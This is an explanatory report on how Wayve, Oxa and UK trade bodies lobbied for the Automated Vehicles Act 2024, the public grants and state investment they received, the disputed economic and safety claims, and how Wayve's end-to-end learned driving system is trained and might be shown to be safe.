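# Wayve, Oxa and the UK self-driving industry's lobbying on the Automated Vehicles Act

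## Who are Wayve, Oxa and the trade bodies, and what law and public money are at stake?

Wayve and Oxa are British companies that develop software for self-driving vehicles. Together with two trade bodies, the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT) and techUK, they pressed Parliament to pass the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets the legal framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. The Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024. Most of it cannot operate until ministers make detailed regulations, known as secondary legislation, so the companies and trade bodies then pressed ministers to move faster. Lobbying, in the neutral sense, includes both public and private efforts to influence law and policy.

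### The companies and the trade bodies

Researchers from the University of Cambridge founded Wayve in 2017, and the company is now based in London. It licenses a driving system, the AI Driver, to carmakers, which fit it to their own vehicles. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, describes one product that covers several degrees of automation. In "hands off" driving the human still watches the road, in "eyes off" driving the human can stop watching for part of the trip, and the most automated form has no human driver. Hands-off driving will reach car buyers first, since Nissan plans to build Wayve's software into its driver-assistance system from fiscal year 2027. Wayve also works with the ride-hailing company Uber, and Wayve (2026) announced in September that supervised rides had begun in London, with a licensed driver at the wheel.

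Wayve is very well funded for a British start-up. It had raised $1.3 billion by July 2024, according to *Making waves in the autonomous driving industry* (Agwan, 2024). In February 2026 Wayve (2026) announced another $1.2 billion, at a valuation of $8.6 billion. The company also gives a total of $1.5 billion for that round, which includes money that Uber will pay only as robotaxi deployments reach agreed milestones. Several investors are also customers or suppliers. BusinessCloud lists Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Stellantis and Uber alongside the chip companies NVIDIA, AMD, Arm and Qualcomm. The encyclopedia entry *Wayve* puts the staff at about 1,000 in 2026.

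Two Oxford University professors, Paul Newman and Ingmar Posner, founded Oxa in 2014 as a spin-out from the university. It was called Oxbotica until 2023. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, credits it in *Driverless technology leader Oxbotica strikes $47 million deal* with the first public test of a self-driving vehicle by a company in the UK, in 2016. Oxa sells the software that drives a vehicle, called Oxa Driver, and the tools for developing it. Its customers include the logistics companies DHL and Vantec and the oil company bp, and the work is mostly repetitive driving at ports, airports, factories and solar farms. The Next Web, in *Oxa secures $103M Series D first close* (2026), describes the software as designed for such sites rather than for public roads, so Oxa's present business depends less than Wayve's on a law about public roads. This focus is consistent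 with a plan UKRI had already reported, to sell to industrial users first and to urban passenger services later.

The SMMT is the UK motor industry's trade body, representing vehicle makers and their suppliers. techUK is the equivalent body for technology companies. Both have memberships far wider than the handful of firms developing self-driving systems, but they have close ties to those firms. For example, the display at the SMMT's annual conference on connected vehicles in March 2024 included a Ford Ranger from Oxa (SMMT, 2024).

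### How the Act works

In 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that recommend changes to the law, began a four-year review that led to the Act. The Act largely follows their recommendations, as the law firm Freshfields noted in *Automated Vehicles Bill passes through UK Parliament*. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) sets out the stages, which are easiest to understand through the example of a company that wants to run driverless taxis.

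The taxi first needs type approval, the long-established check that a vehicle model meets technical rules on safety, security and environmental performance before it goes on sale. The Vehicle Certification Agency, a government body, carries out the check. Most of the rules come from a United Nations forum. When the government consulted on safety principles in 2025, only one UN regulation for self-driving was in place. It covers automated lane keeping, only on motorways and at up to 70 miles per hour, and no vehicle with such a system had been approved for UK roads. A broader regulation was still being prepared.

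The next step is authorisation, in which the same agency decides whether the taxi passes the "self-driving test" in section 1 of the Act. The taxi must have a feature intended to let it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car with a safety driver (a trained person at the wheel who watches the system and takes over when needed) is therefore not travelling autonomously, however rarely that person touches the controls. The test also depends on place and circumstances, so a vehicle could pass for one city and fail for another.

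Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, the company legally responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. The Transport Secretary must be satisfied that this company has a good reputation, sound finances and the ability to do the job. If a carmaker buys its driving software from another company, the two will presumably have to agree which of them takes on the role.

An authorisation also specifies whether the self-driving feature needs a user-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who can take over when asked. The driverless taxi has no such person, so the Act treats it as no-user-in-charge and requires a licensed operator to oversee the journey, keep the vehicle roadworthy and respond to breakdowns and other incidents. One company can be both the self-driving entity and the operator.

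Once the taxi is in service, a regulator monitors whether it still drives safely and legally. The regulator can look into a single collision or a pattern across a fleet, such as repeatedly running red lights. It can issue compliance notices and fines, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. A company that misleads regulators about safety may face prosecution. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame, as their counterparts already do for air, rail and marine accidents. The Transport Secretary must also publish a yearly assessment of how self-driving vehicles are performing.

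Section 2 of the Act requires the Transport Secretary to write a Statement of Safety Principles, which the agency and the regulator will both use. The statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that they make roads safer than they would otherwise be. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence* treats the first aim as a higher bar than the average driver, who may be skilled enough but not always careful. It describes a careful driver as unimpaired, attentive, cautious and obedient to traffic rules. It treats competence as more a matter of degree, which includes anticipating what other road users will do and coping with unfamiliar situations.

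The call for evidence left the method of measurement open. A manufacturer might model a careful and competent driver and compare its vehicle with that model scenario by scenario, or it might compare the vehicle's record with aggregate statistics on how people drive.

The Act creates the roles and powers but leaves most of the working rules to ministers. In December 2025, more than eighteen months after Royal Assent, the Department for Transport was still asking for evidence on authorisation, operator licensing, insurance and sanctions, with responses due by 5 March 2026. The Statement of Safety Principles needs further consultation and then a vote in both Houses of Parliament. The government's target for the secondary legislation is the second half of 2027. For a company with software to sell, that timetable mattered as much as the Act itself. The industry later took a particular interest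 in the APS permit for taxi-like and bus-like services, which ministers could bring in early.

### CCAV and its grants

The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV) is responsible for implementing the Act. The government set it up in 2015 as a joint unit of the transport and business departments, as UKRI notes in *Safe, secure and autonomous vehicle projects get funding boost*. For the next decade CCAV developed policy on self-driving vehicles and funded trials of them.

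Throughout the campaign for the Act, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV) both wrote the rules for self-driving vehicles and funded the companies that would have to follow them. It appears no longer to fund them. In July 2025 Zenzic (2025), an organisation that government and industry created to promote self-driving technology, still described CCAV as a joint unit and named it as the funder of a new set of grants. By 26 March 2026 the government's register entry, *Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, listed the Department for Transport as its only parent, and CCAV now describes its work as implementing the Act. Zenzic's *CAM Pathfinder Enhancements Projects* names the Department for Business and Trade as the funder of the same grants.

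CCAV gave out its money through competitions run by Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. Companies, universities and councils applied in groups, and a grant covered part of each partner's costs. Under the rules in Innovate UK's *Commercialising Connected and Automated Mobility*, a small company could claim up to 70% of its costs on research some way from the market and up to 45% on work closer to it. For a large company, the limits were 50% and 25%.

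Oxa did well out of this system. It developed its technology "over a series of Innovate UK-supported projects", according to Innovate UK's *Oxbotica develops AI-based brain for self driving cars* (2019). The first was a small study of camera-based driving, listed in Innovate UK's *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles Feasibility Competition Results*. Oxbotica became known for a later project, DRIVEN. Innovate UK's *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles 2 Stream 1 CRD Competition Results* (2017) lists its partners and costs. Oxbotica led a group that included Oxford's robotics institute, the insurer XL Catlin, Transport for London and the communications firm Westbourne. They proposed to run six cars in live traffic between Oxford and London, and to build a system that would assess risk in real time and price insurance accordingly. UKRI's *Self-driving vehicles challenge* records a fleet in urban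 and inter-urban areas, "culminating in autonomous journeys within London and Oxford" rather than between them.

Project Endeavour followed, from March 2019 to autumn 2021. DG Cities, one of the partners, says the project aimed to test the building blocks of future services through live trials. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that six Ford Mondeos ran in Oxford, then Birmingham, then London. The project also produced a safety assessment useful to a regulator. Over three days in February 2021, the standards body BSI assessed Oxbotica's safety case, the document in which a developer argues from evidence that its system is safe. According to BSI's *Driving standards for autonomous vehicles with Project Endeavour*, the auditors had first merged a published British specification with CCAV's code of practice to get a single set of criteria.

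Oxa's best-known passenger service is the Harlander shuttle in Belfast. Belfast Harbour led the bid, and the UK government did not list Oxa among the partners when it announced the award in February 2023. By November 2023, Belfast City Council had named Oxa and promised two vehicles, each carrying up to 40 people, 20 of them seated, in *Details of Belfast's first self-driving shuttle buses revealed* (2023). The service that opened in August 2025 uses shuttles for up to eight people on a one-mile loop in the Titanic Quarter, linking a railway station to an innovation district, according to Hernández Dalas (2026) in *Oxa closes Series D funding to bring industrial mobility automation to market*. Belfast is outside Great Britain, so the Act's scheme does not apply there.

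Three further awards went to less visible work. In a project called Shift, which Computer Weekly covered, Oxbotica studied the likely effect of self-driving services on city traffic. Innovate UK's *Competition Results Automotive Exceptional Projects 2018* (2018) lists an award for its work with the defence company QinetiQ on off-road navigation without GPS. Oxbotica also worked with the online grocer Ocado on driverless deliveries.

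Wayve's record of awards is much shorter. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles' *Make it British* lists Wayve's one sizeable award, for DriveSafeAI, a project on proving that learned driving systems are safe. A follow-up on simulated testing, DriveSAFESim, came in 2025.

| Project | Date | Main partners | Public grant | Company's own share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oxa** | | | | | |
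| Camera-based driving study | about 2015 | none listed | £174,783 | £174,783 | Innovate UK |
| DRIVEN | award 2017 | University of Oxford, XL Catlin, TRL, Transport for London | £8.6m | £4.85m | Innovate UK |
| Shift | not given | Imperial College London, Transport for London | £1.58m | not published | Computer Weekly |
| Off-road navigation | award 2018 | QinetiQ | £1.52m | £1.26m | Innovate UK |
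| Project Endeavour | 2019–2021 | DG Cities, Immense, TRL, BSI, Oxfordshire County Council | £11.6m | not published | UKRI |
| Driverless deliveries | not given | Ocado | part of £2.3m for four projects | not published | UKRI |
| Harlander | award 2023 | Belfast Harbour | £5.5m | not published | UK government |
| P-CAL, container transport at the Port of Tyne | award 2025 | Nissan, Vantec, Newcastle University | not published | not published | Zenzic |
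| **Wayve** | | | | | |
| DriveSafeAI | award 2023 | University of Warwick | £1.9m | not published | Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles |
| DriveSAFESim | award 2025 | University of Warwick | not published | not published | Zenzic |

Oxbotica's proposed grants total about £6.3 million across the three awards for which the competition results give its own share. Each grant was set at exactly 70% of the company's costs and was subject to conditions. Wayve received less. Its share of £1.9 million is small compared with the $1.3 billion it had raised by mid-2024, and the 2025 award fell under the part of subsidy law reserved for small sums. Just Auto reports that Wayve's 2026 agreement with the government commits no public funding.

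Larger totals quoted for the whole sector can include private money. The SMMT figure of more than £600 million since 2015 combines government and industry investment in trials. In the 2023 round that included Harlander, government provided almost £42 million of the £81 million. In DRIVEN the public share was nearer 70%. If the public share of the £600 million fell somewhere in that range, it would be between about £300 million and £415 million, though two examples are a thin basis for an estimate. The other common figure, over £400 million on more than 90 projects, could be the public part of the larger sum or an earlier joint total, but there is no way to tell without a breakdown.

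### The state as investor

In 2026 public bodies also invested in both companies. Oxa received the larger sum. In March the National Wealth Fund announced that it was investing $50 million (£37 million) in the company, close to half of the money raised at that stage (*Oxa Raises $103m in Series D First Close*, 2026). The fund is a policy bank that the government set up to draw private investment into priority areas (Institute for Government, *National Wealth Fund*).

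A week earlier, the British Business Bank had announced it was investing £25 million in Wayve. This was one of the bank's largest direct investments, but less than 3% of Wayve's $1.2 billion round. The bank had held an indirect stake since 2019 through a fund run by the venture capital firm Balderton. The bank's press release said the deal did not imply government endorsement of Wayve, and quoted the Business Secretary, Peter Kyle, calling it "a big vote of confidence" in the company.

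An MP asked the business department what it had discussed with the bank before the announcement on 25 February. Blair McDougall, a minister there, replied on 12 March (*Wayve*, 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament). The bank had told the department on the morning of 20 February that it had finished negotiating with Wayve. McDougall said that ministers and officials did not know before then that the bank was considering an investment, and that discussions over the next five days focused on how to announce it. The question was about the business department's contact with the bank, so the answer does not cover the Department for Transport, which was writing the rules, or anything Wayve itself may have told ministers.

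## How did the industry press for the Act between 2022 and 2024?

The two Law Commissions published their final recommendations in January 2022, and the companies then needed parliamentary time. The government announced self-driving legislation in the Queen's Speech that May. According to the Transport Committee's *Self-driving vehicles* (2023), ministers said in August that the legislation would form part of a forthcoming Transport Bill and that the first vehicles would be in service by 2025. But by late October the government had dropped the Transport Bill, and the country had its third Transport Secretary in two months.

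### The hearing of October 2022

On 26 October 2022 Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, and Paul Newman, Oxbotica's chief technology officer, gave evidence to the Transport Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Department for Transport. Kendall's main point, according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), was that the law had to come in that parliamentary session. He said a delay would put the 2025 date at risk and mean that other countries developed the intellectual property. Newman was less worried about Oxbotica's prospects, since its contracts were global, but thought it absurd for Britain to build the technology and then go without it. He said ministers had done the hard thinking and now had to finish the job.

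When the MP Ruth Cadbury asked whether the technology could already do more than the rules allowed, Kendall said no. This surprised the chair, Huw Merriman, who had assumed that inventors run ahead of regulators. Kendall said every Wayve vehicle had a safety operator behind the wheel and would need one for "the next couple of years", because the system could not yet handle all scenarios alone.

The product was not yet finished, but Kendall argued that passing a bill in 2022 or 2023 would leave time to write detailed rules by 2025, when the technology might be ready. Kendall also argued that investors would put in more money if they knew the date, and that without a legal definition of "safe", less careful companies might put vehicles on the road.

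The hearing was one of several ways the companies reached politicians. Kendall told the committee that Wayve had given "a few" of the recent ministers a ride. Merriman closed the session by saying that the committee was arranging a visit to Wayve and would bring another transport minister, and the committee did later visit. Newman had advised the Department for Transport through its science advisory committee and sat on a similar body for the Prime Minister. Such posts give a company founder standing with officials, though Newman did not say whether self-driving law came up in either role. Kendall and Newman both said their relations with government were very good.

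### The letter and the parliamentary group

On 16 December 2022, seventeen organisations wrote to the new Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, asking the government to keep its commitment to legislate by 2025. The insurer AXA UK headed the list of signatories, which included Wayve, Oxbotica, techUK and Honda. The full text is in youTalk-insurance's *Cross-industry letter calls for Government to keep its commitment* (2022).

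The letter represented a narrower range of industry than it appeared to. Seven of its seventeen signatories had a direct commercial interest in Wayve but did not mention this in the letter. They were Wayve itself; its investors Microsoft, Virgin, Baillie Gifford, Firstminute Capital and Ocado; and Asda, its partner in grocery delivery trials. Ocado had also invested in Oxbotica.

The appeal had no quick effect. In April 2023 the Transport Secretary, Mark Harper, told the committee that parliamentary time was likely to be very congested and that he could not guarantee a bill.

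An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) for self-driving vehicles launched the same month. APPGs are informal groups of MPs and peers that can take outside sponsors. This one grew out of an earlier group on connected and automated mobility, and its sponsors were Wayve, AXA, the law firm Burges Salmon and the engineering consultancy WSP. It described itself as the voice of the sector in Parliament. Its address for enquiries was at Hanbury Strategy, a public affairs consultancy, which is evidence that Hanbury handled the group's correspondence but does not show who paid for the work.

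The APPG for Self-Driving Vehicles ran a consultation from June 2023 and published the results that autumn in *The economic, environmental, and safety benefits of self-driving vehicles* (2023). Its first two recommendations were a bill in that year's King's Speech and a scheme for driverless trials within months.

The group's chair, the Conservative MP Ben Everitt, openly thanked the sponsors by name in the foreword. The participant lists give reason to doubt the claim to an "independent" consensus. All four sponsors took part in the first workshop, alongside Oxa (formerly Oxbotica), the SMMT, Tesla and Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent. CCAV, which was working on the legislation, attended both workshops. The lists include no trade union and no organisation of cyclists, pedestrians or disabled people.

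The group also said that the obstacles facing developers were regulatory and that the law was failing to keep pace with innovation. The head of one of its sponsors had told MPs nearly the opposite a year earlier.

The group stated that the sector did not need "significant additional public funding" to reach the market. Recommendation 4 was nevertheless for the government to increase funding for research into how communication technology could cut emissions and improve safety. The two positions are compatible, since research into wider benefits is different from a subsidy for launching a product. But SMMT's *Connected and Automated Mobility* (2023) sought support for launches too. It called for "deployment funding" to reduce the risk to private investors, and suggested that the state take minority stakes in promising start-ups.

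### From the King's Speech to Royal Assent

The government included the Automated Vehicles Bill in the King's Speech of November 2023 and introduced it that month. By then the Transport Committee had also called for urgent legislation, and Sunak had just hosted a summit on AI safety, which the APPG had cited as a reason to act. It is not possible to say which of these led the government to prioritise the bill.

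Once the bill reached the Commons, the industry's main aim was to get it through unchanged. In its *Response to the Automated Vehicles Bill Call for Evidence* (2024), Oxa told MPs that the bill was sensible, comprehensive and proportionate. The trade body techUK went further in its submission, *Automated Vehicles Bill* (2024), stating that the bill "requires no further amendment". It wanted technical detail left to secondary legislation, arguing that a prescriptive Act would soon be out of date. Waymo (2024) asked for one change, to stop the conditions on a passenger permit from contradicting those the Transport Secretary had already attached to the vehicle's authorisation.

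In March 2024 the SMMT's chief executive, Mike Hawes, said that self-driving vehicles were unlikely on British roads before 2026 even if the bill kept to its timetable, and that a delay past the general election would push the date to nearer 2030. Harper spoke at the same conference and promised "a transport revolution", as reported in The Independent's *No self-driving cars until 2030 if legislation delayed, automotive body warns*. The SMMT also released a poll in which 29% of adults said they would use an automated bus, shuttle or taxi if one were available that day. It presented this as a sign of demand, although most respondents did not say they would use one.

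The bill received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, and Sunak called the election two days later. Hawes welcomed "a watershed moment" and promised to collaborate closely on the secondary legislation, according to the SMMT.

### Would investment leave, and would cars wait until 2030?

Oxa had the best evidence that delay was harmful. In March 2024 its American partner Beep launched a passenger shuttle in Florida using Oxa's software. Oxa told MPs that it had gone to the United States first because the law there offered a clear path to running vehicles without a driver.

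In that case, though, a service went abroad while Oxa kept its headquarters in Oxford. The claim that research and investment would follow has less support. Kendall warned of ideas moving offshore, but said in the same answer that Wayve had raised another $260 million and was investing heavily in its UK work. Waymo had employed engineers in Britain since 2019 to work on a driverless service that it ran only in American cities. Developers can evidently do research in one country and sell rides in another. Britain most clearly stood to lose early use of the vehicles, which is close to what Newman had said.

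Developers used the same threat to argue for more lenient rules as well as quick legislation. They told the APPG that if Britain set its safety controls too high, the industry might choose markets with "less restrictive engineering requirements".

The SMMT did not explain how it arrived at the 2030 date. The election had to take place by 28 January 2025, and the bill needed only about six months in Parliament. A new government could have taken up the nearly finished text and lost a year, perhaps two. A delay from 2026 to 2030 assumes that it would have given the subject low priority. That was possible, since Sunak's government had let more than a year pass between the loss of the Transport Bill and the new one, but the SMMT presented a political guess as a timetable. It had also predicted that cars with automated lane keeping could reach British roads by early 2023, and none did.

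Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in testing automated vehicles at the University of Warwick, raised a different problem with the focus on an Act. He told the Transport Committee that even if Britain had primary legislation the next day, it could not approve a vehicle, because nobody had settled the detailed safety requirements.

### Where the £42 billion and £66 billion came from

The Department for Transport told the committee that the UK self-driving market could be worth "as much as" £42 billion by 2035, with up to 38,000 jobs. It also cited a forecast that 40% of new cars could have self-driving features by then, which the SMMT traces to a study by the Connected Places Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre. The £42 billion probably comes from the same study. It is the value of sales, which is different from how much richer the country would be, because someone who buys a self-driving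 car usually buys it instead of an ordinary one.

The figures also changed as campaigners repeated them. The December 2022 letter cited 49,000 skilled jobs and 23,000 indirect ones. The APPG's report gave a figure of 35,000 jobs in its summary and 38,000 a few pages later.

The SMMT's £66 billion a year by 2040 measures something broader. The consultancy KPMG produced it with an economic model, and Innovate UK paid for the study. KPMG compared 2040 with the present and added up these effects:

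| Effect in 2040 | £ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Shorter or easier journeys for private travellers | 35 |
| Productivity and savings for off-road businesses | 16 |
| Wider economic effects and taxes | 10 |
| Productivity and savings for on-road businesses | 6 |
| Gains to producers and their suppliers | 3 |
| Fewer accidents | 3 |
| Cost of increased vehicle use | −7 |
| **Total** | **66** |

More than half of the total is the benefit to private travellers, calculated using the Department for Transport's usual method of valuing journeys in money. This benefit is legitimate to count, but it is not income. The SMMT classed only £34 billion as "real economic impact" and the rest as welfare. The companies that make the technology, whose growth was the main reason given for hurrying, account for £3 billion together with their suppliers.

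A second breakdown attributes £24 billion to off-road uses such as mines, farms and warehouses. The SMMT noted that vehicles on enclosed private land do not normally face the strict rules that govern road vehicles, so a substantial part of the projected value did not depend on the bill. In March 2024 the SMMT used a narrower figure of £38 billion, which covered only passenger cars and services.

KPMG tested its assumptions and got a range of £55 billion to £77 billion. All of these results assume regulatory reform, supportive public and private investment, and adoption starting in earnest in the later 2020s. By 2040, 10% of cars could drive themselves with a person ready to take over, and another 14% could do so without anyone on standby in the conditions they were designed for.

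An earlier KPMG study for the SMMT had forecast £51 billion a year by 2030, a figure Waymo was still quoting in 2024. The newer forecast was higher, but it was for a date ten years later.

### Human error and drivers' jobs

In November 2023 the SMMT wrote that human error was "a contributory factor" in up to 88% of road accidents, citing a government press release. Four months later it cited the same press release for a very different claim, that some nine in ten collisions were "caused by driver error". In the Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022) of 16 November, Becky Guy of the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) accepted the statistic but warned that other things usually contribute to a crash as well. A driver's misjudgement at a badly designed junction in the rain counts as human error, but a computer would face the same junction and the same rain. Guy was also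 worried about cars that hand control back at short notice, perhaps to someone reading a newspaper.

Insurance research quoted by the APPG put the saving to the NHS at £2.3 billion a year. This figure assumed that self-driving vehicles would eliminate all of the 85% of accidents in which human error plays a part, although removing human error would not necessarily prevent every one of them. The letter to Sunak had promised 93% fewer accidents by 2040.

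The SMMT's own forecast was much lower, at 3,900 fewer deaths and 60,000 fewer serious accidents between 2023 and 2040, or about 3,500 a year on average for the two combined. That is roughly an eighth of the 29,742 people killed or seriously injured on Britain's roads in 2022, far below nine tenths. The comparison is inexact because the forecast counts serious accidents rather than people seriously injured, and the savings would grow over time. In its evidence to the committee, the SMMT had expected the same 3,900 lives to be saved within the decade.

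Waymo had better evidence than any forecast. Over 7.1 million driverless miles in three American cities, it reported 57% fewer police-recorded crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, and more than 80% fewer crashes causing injury. This is good evidence that Waymo's system was safer in those cities, but 7.1 million miles is too few to show much about deaths, which in Britain occur about once every 140 million miles.

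The transport writer Christian Wolmar told MPs in March 2023 that driverless cars were "always three years" away, that they might never cope with a crowded street such as London's Holborn, and that some £250 million of public money had gone on a technology with no clear purpose (the Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023)). His doubts about feasibility were already out of date. Kendall had ridden in a car with nobody in the front seat in Phoenix, and Waymo served more than 700,000 such rides in 2023. Wolmar had a better question about cost: where the saving would come from if a bus still needed a member of staff on board, given that training a driver is cheap.

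For many services, self-driving vehicles would save money by removing the driver's wage. In the SMMT's example of a self-driving lorry, costs fall by 30% to 60%, partly through lower driver costs. Ian Wainwright of the Chartered Institute of Logistics and Transport raised the effect on jobs with the committee. The MPs gave the issue one sentence, noting that jobs might be lost and new ones created, and made no recommendation. The SMMT publicised an estimate of 342,000 additional jobs across the economy, derived from the predicted rise in GDP, but its announcement gave no estimate of how many people would lose driving work (SMMT's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023)).

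### The dispute over the careful and competent standard

In 2022 the government proposed that self-driving vehicles should be as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Kendall endorsed that level at the October hearing, saying that Wayve would never deploy anything less safe.

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, thought the public might want much more. Stilgoe argued that an improvement in average safety is a poor defence when a particular company's vehicle has killed someone, especially if the people exposed to the new risk are not those who benefit. Railways and airlines already face far stricter expectations than motorists. Simon Morgan of the Institute of Highway Engineers suggested a target 50% or 75% better than a human driver. Others found the phrase too imprecise to use. The SMMT's witness, David Wong, supported the standard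 but conceded that it lacked a clear legal meaning.

The Transport Committee sided with the critics in September 2023, calling the proposal "too weak and too vague". Its MPs had visited Wayve and said they were "unfailingly" impressed by the people they met. They wanted the bill as urgently as Kendall did, but the companies' hospitality had not persuaded them on safety.

The government replied that careful and competent drivers are safer than average ones. Jesse Norman, then the responsible minister, wanted the careful and competent standard in primary legislation but feared that putting it there would make it harder to raise later. The bill as introduced left it out. The House of Lords then added it to what became section 2 of the Act, as a minimum for the safety principles to aim at.

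The amendment gave the standard legal force without raising it. Because the standard is a minimum, the amendment also largely addresses Norman's worry. techUK and Waymo supported the change, and techUK said the industry expected its vehicles to exceed the standard. This was an easy concession for companies that had accepted the standard since 2022. The Act did not include the tougher threshold the committee wanted.

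### How far did the companies shape the text?

By the time of the public campaign, there was little left for the companies to change. In October 2022, Kendall and Newman were asked what they would alter in the government's approach, and neither named anything new. Kendall said Wayve had made a number of recommendations to the Law Commissions, "many of which have been taken up", and Newman referred to Oxbotica's detailed reply. If the industry influenced the content of the Act, it mostly did so during the Commissions' four-year review. That review was an open consultation in which insurers, safety groups and academics also took part, and agreement between a company's submission and the final text does not prove that one caused the other. The Commissions also recommended measures that a company would be unlikely to ask for, such as criminal liability for hiding safety information from the regulator.

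The later campaign was about timing, with the companies pressing ministers to do what they had already promised. The two sides also shared evidence. The industry quoted the government's own £42 billion figure and its press release on human error, and a government agency had paid for the £66 billion estimate.

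## How does Wayve's learned driving work, and what did it ask regulators to accept?

The Act sets one safety standard for every self-driving vehicle, whatever software it runs. Wayve leaves most of the driving to a single neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers write. This makes the software cheaper to take to a new city but harder to check, which helps explain what Wayve asked of regulators.

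### One network in place of separate parts

Older self-driving systems split driving among separate modules. Suppose a cyclist ahead is about to swing out around a parked van. A perception module identifies the cyclist and the van in the sensor data, and a mapping module works out the car's exact position on a detailed 3D map, known as an HD map, that the company made by surveying the roads in advance. A prediction module estimates where the cyclist will go next. A planning module then chooses a path and speed, and a control module turns these into steering and braking. Engineers can test each module separately and can often trace a mistake to the module that caused it.

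In *Driving Change* (Fabris, 2025), a company presentation, Wayve calls this older design AV1.0 and its own AV2.0. In AV2.0, a single network takes in a route and data from cameras and other sensors, then produces a driving plan that the vehicle's controls carry out. In *Riding the Wayve of AV 2.0, Driven by Generative AI*, Marks describes a single model that can manage perception, planning and control. Marks was writing for NVIDIA, one of Wayve's investors.

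AV2.0 still uses a map, though a much simpler one. Kendall told the Transport Committee in 2022 that Wayve's cars follow a sat-nav route much as a human driver would. He said the car should be able to keep driving or pull over safely if the map was wrong or the connection failed.

Learned driving is commercially attractive because Wayve does not have to survey each city first. Sarah Gates, then Wayve's director of public policy, argued in *Unlocking the safe deployment of embodied artificial intelligence through intelligent regulation* (2023) that HD maps, expensive sensors and hand-written rules made older systems slow and costly to move to new places. *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Sequoia Capital's interview with Kendall, reports that adapting to a new city or vehicle takes weeks. By 2026 Wayve was advertising drives in more than 500 cities without prior training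 in them, in a funding announcement that Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan reproduced as *UK self-driving firm Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform*. That figure does not show how often a safety driver had to step in.

The engineering institution IET reported that Wayve designed its early system around a "camera-first" set of sensors. The set was still small in December 2025, when an outside engineer rode in a development car in Germany. Dickmann (2025) wrote in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* that the morning had turned healthy scepticism into "cautious optimism".

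### Learning by imitation, and where it breaks down

Training begins with recordings of people driving. For each recorded moment, the network receives what the sensors picked up and proposes an action. A formula called a loss function then measures how far this is from what the human driver did. A simple version is:

loss = average of (network's action − driver's action)²

If the driver steered 2 degrees to the left and the network outputs 3 degrees, the penalty is 1. If it outputs 5 degrees, the penalty is 9. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's internal settings to reduce the average penalty.

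A network can score very well on the recordings and still drive badly, because on the road its own actions determine the situations it faces next. If it steers slightly wide and ends up 30 centimetres too close to the kerb, the data contain few examples of how to recover, because the human drivers were rarely in that position. Its next action is then likely to be a little worse. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the drive. Recordings of ordinary driving also include very few crashes, and they include whatever bad habits the drivers had.

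Reinforcement learning deals with part of this problem. The network tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, for example for making progress without a collision, so it can learn to recover from positions that no driver demonstrated. *Driving towards AV2.0*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes Wayve's training as a combination of imitation and reinforcement, and adds that the system learned to drive a delivery van as well as a car. The dangerous part of the trial and error has to happen in simulation, because a car can't be allowed to learn about collisions by having them in traffic.

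Wayve builds some of its simulations with world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will develop and how it would change if the car acted differently. It published a technical report on its first world model, GAIA-1, in October 2023, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Wayve issues technical report on first generative world model*. GAIA-1 takes video, text and driving actions and generates video of what might follow. A developer can start from an ordinary recording of a crossing and produce versions in which a pedestrian steps out or the car brakes late. GAIA-2, released in 2025, generates matching views from several cameras. World models also learn from recordings, so they may render a rare event wrongly or never produce it.

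Such a system is hard to judge from outside, as two accounts of hand signals show. Kendall told the committee that a bus driver near Highbury Corner in London had put an arm out and waved, and that the Wayve car had slowed to let the bus pull out. Tech Brew's *UK-based self-driving startup Wayve takes its tech on the road* (2025) describes a reporter's demonstration ride in Detroit almost three years later, during which a construction worker gestured at the car and the safety operator gestured back and took over. A regulator would need to know how often the system misreads gestures, which a demonstration ride cannot show.

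### How many miles would prove it safe?

Deaths are the outcome that matters most, and also the hardest to measure. The earlier figure of one British road death per 140 million miles came from David Metz, a former chief scientist at the Department for Transport, in evidence to the Transport Committee. If a self-driving fleet had the same death rate, r, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than that, n has to be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

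e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ r

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With Metz's figure, it gives 420 million miles. About 1,600 people now die on British roads each year over some 330 billion vehicle miles, or roughly one per 200 million miles, which is a lower rate than Metz's. At that rate, the fleet would need to drive 600 million miles without a death, and more if one occurred.

| Death rate to match | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
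|---|---|---|
| One per 140 million miles (Metz) | 420 million | about 660 million |
| One per 200 million miles (recent average) | 600 million | about 950 million |
| One per 400 million miles (half the recent average) | 1.2 billion | about 1.9 billion |

A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 12 years to reach 600 million miles. By then the company would have replaced the software many times, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

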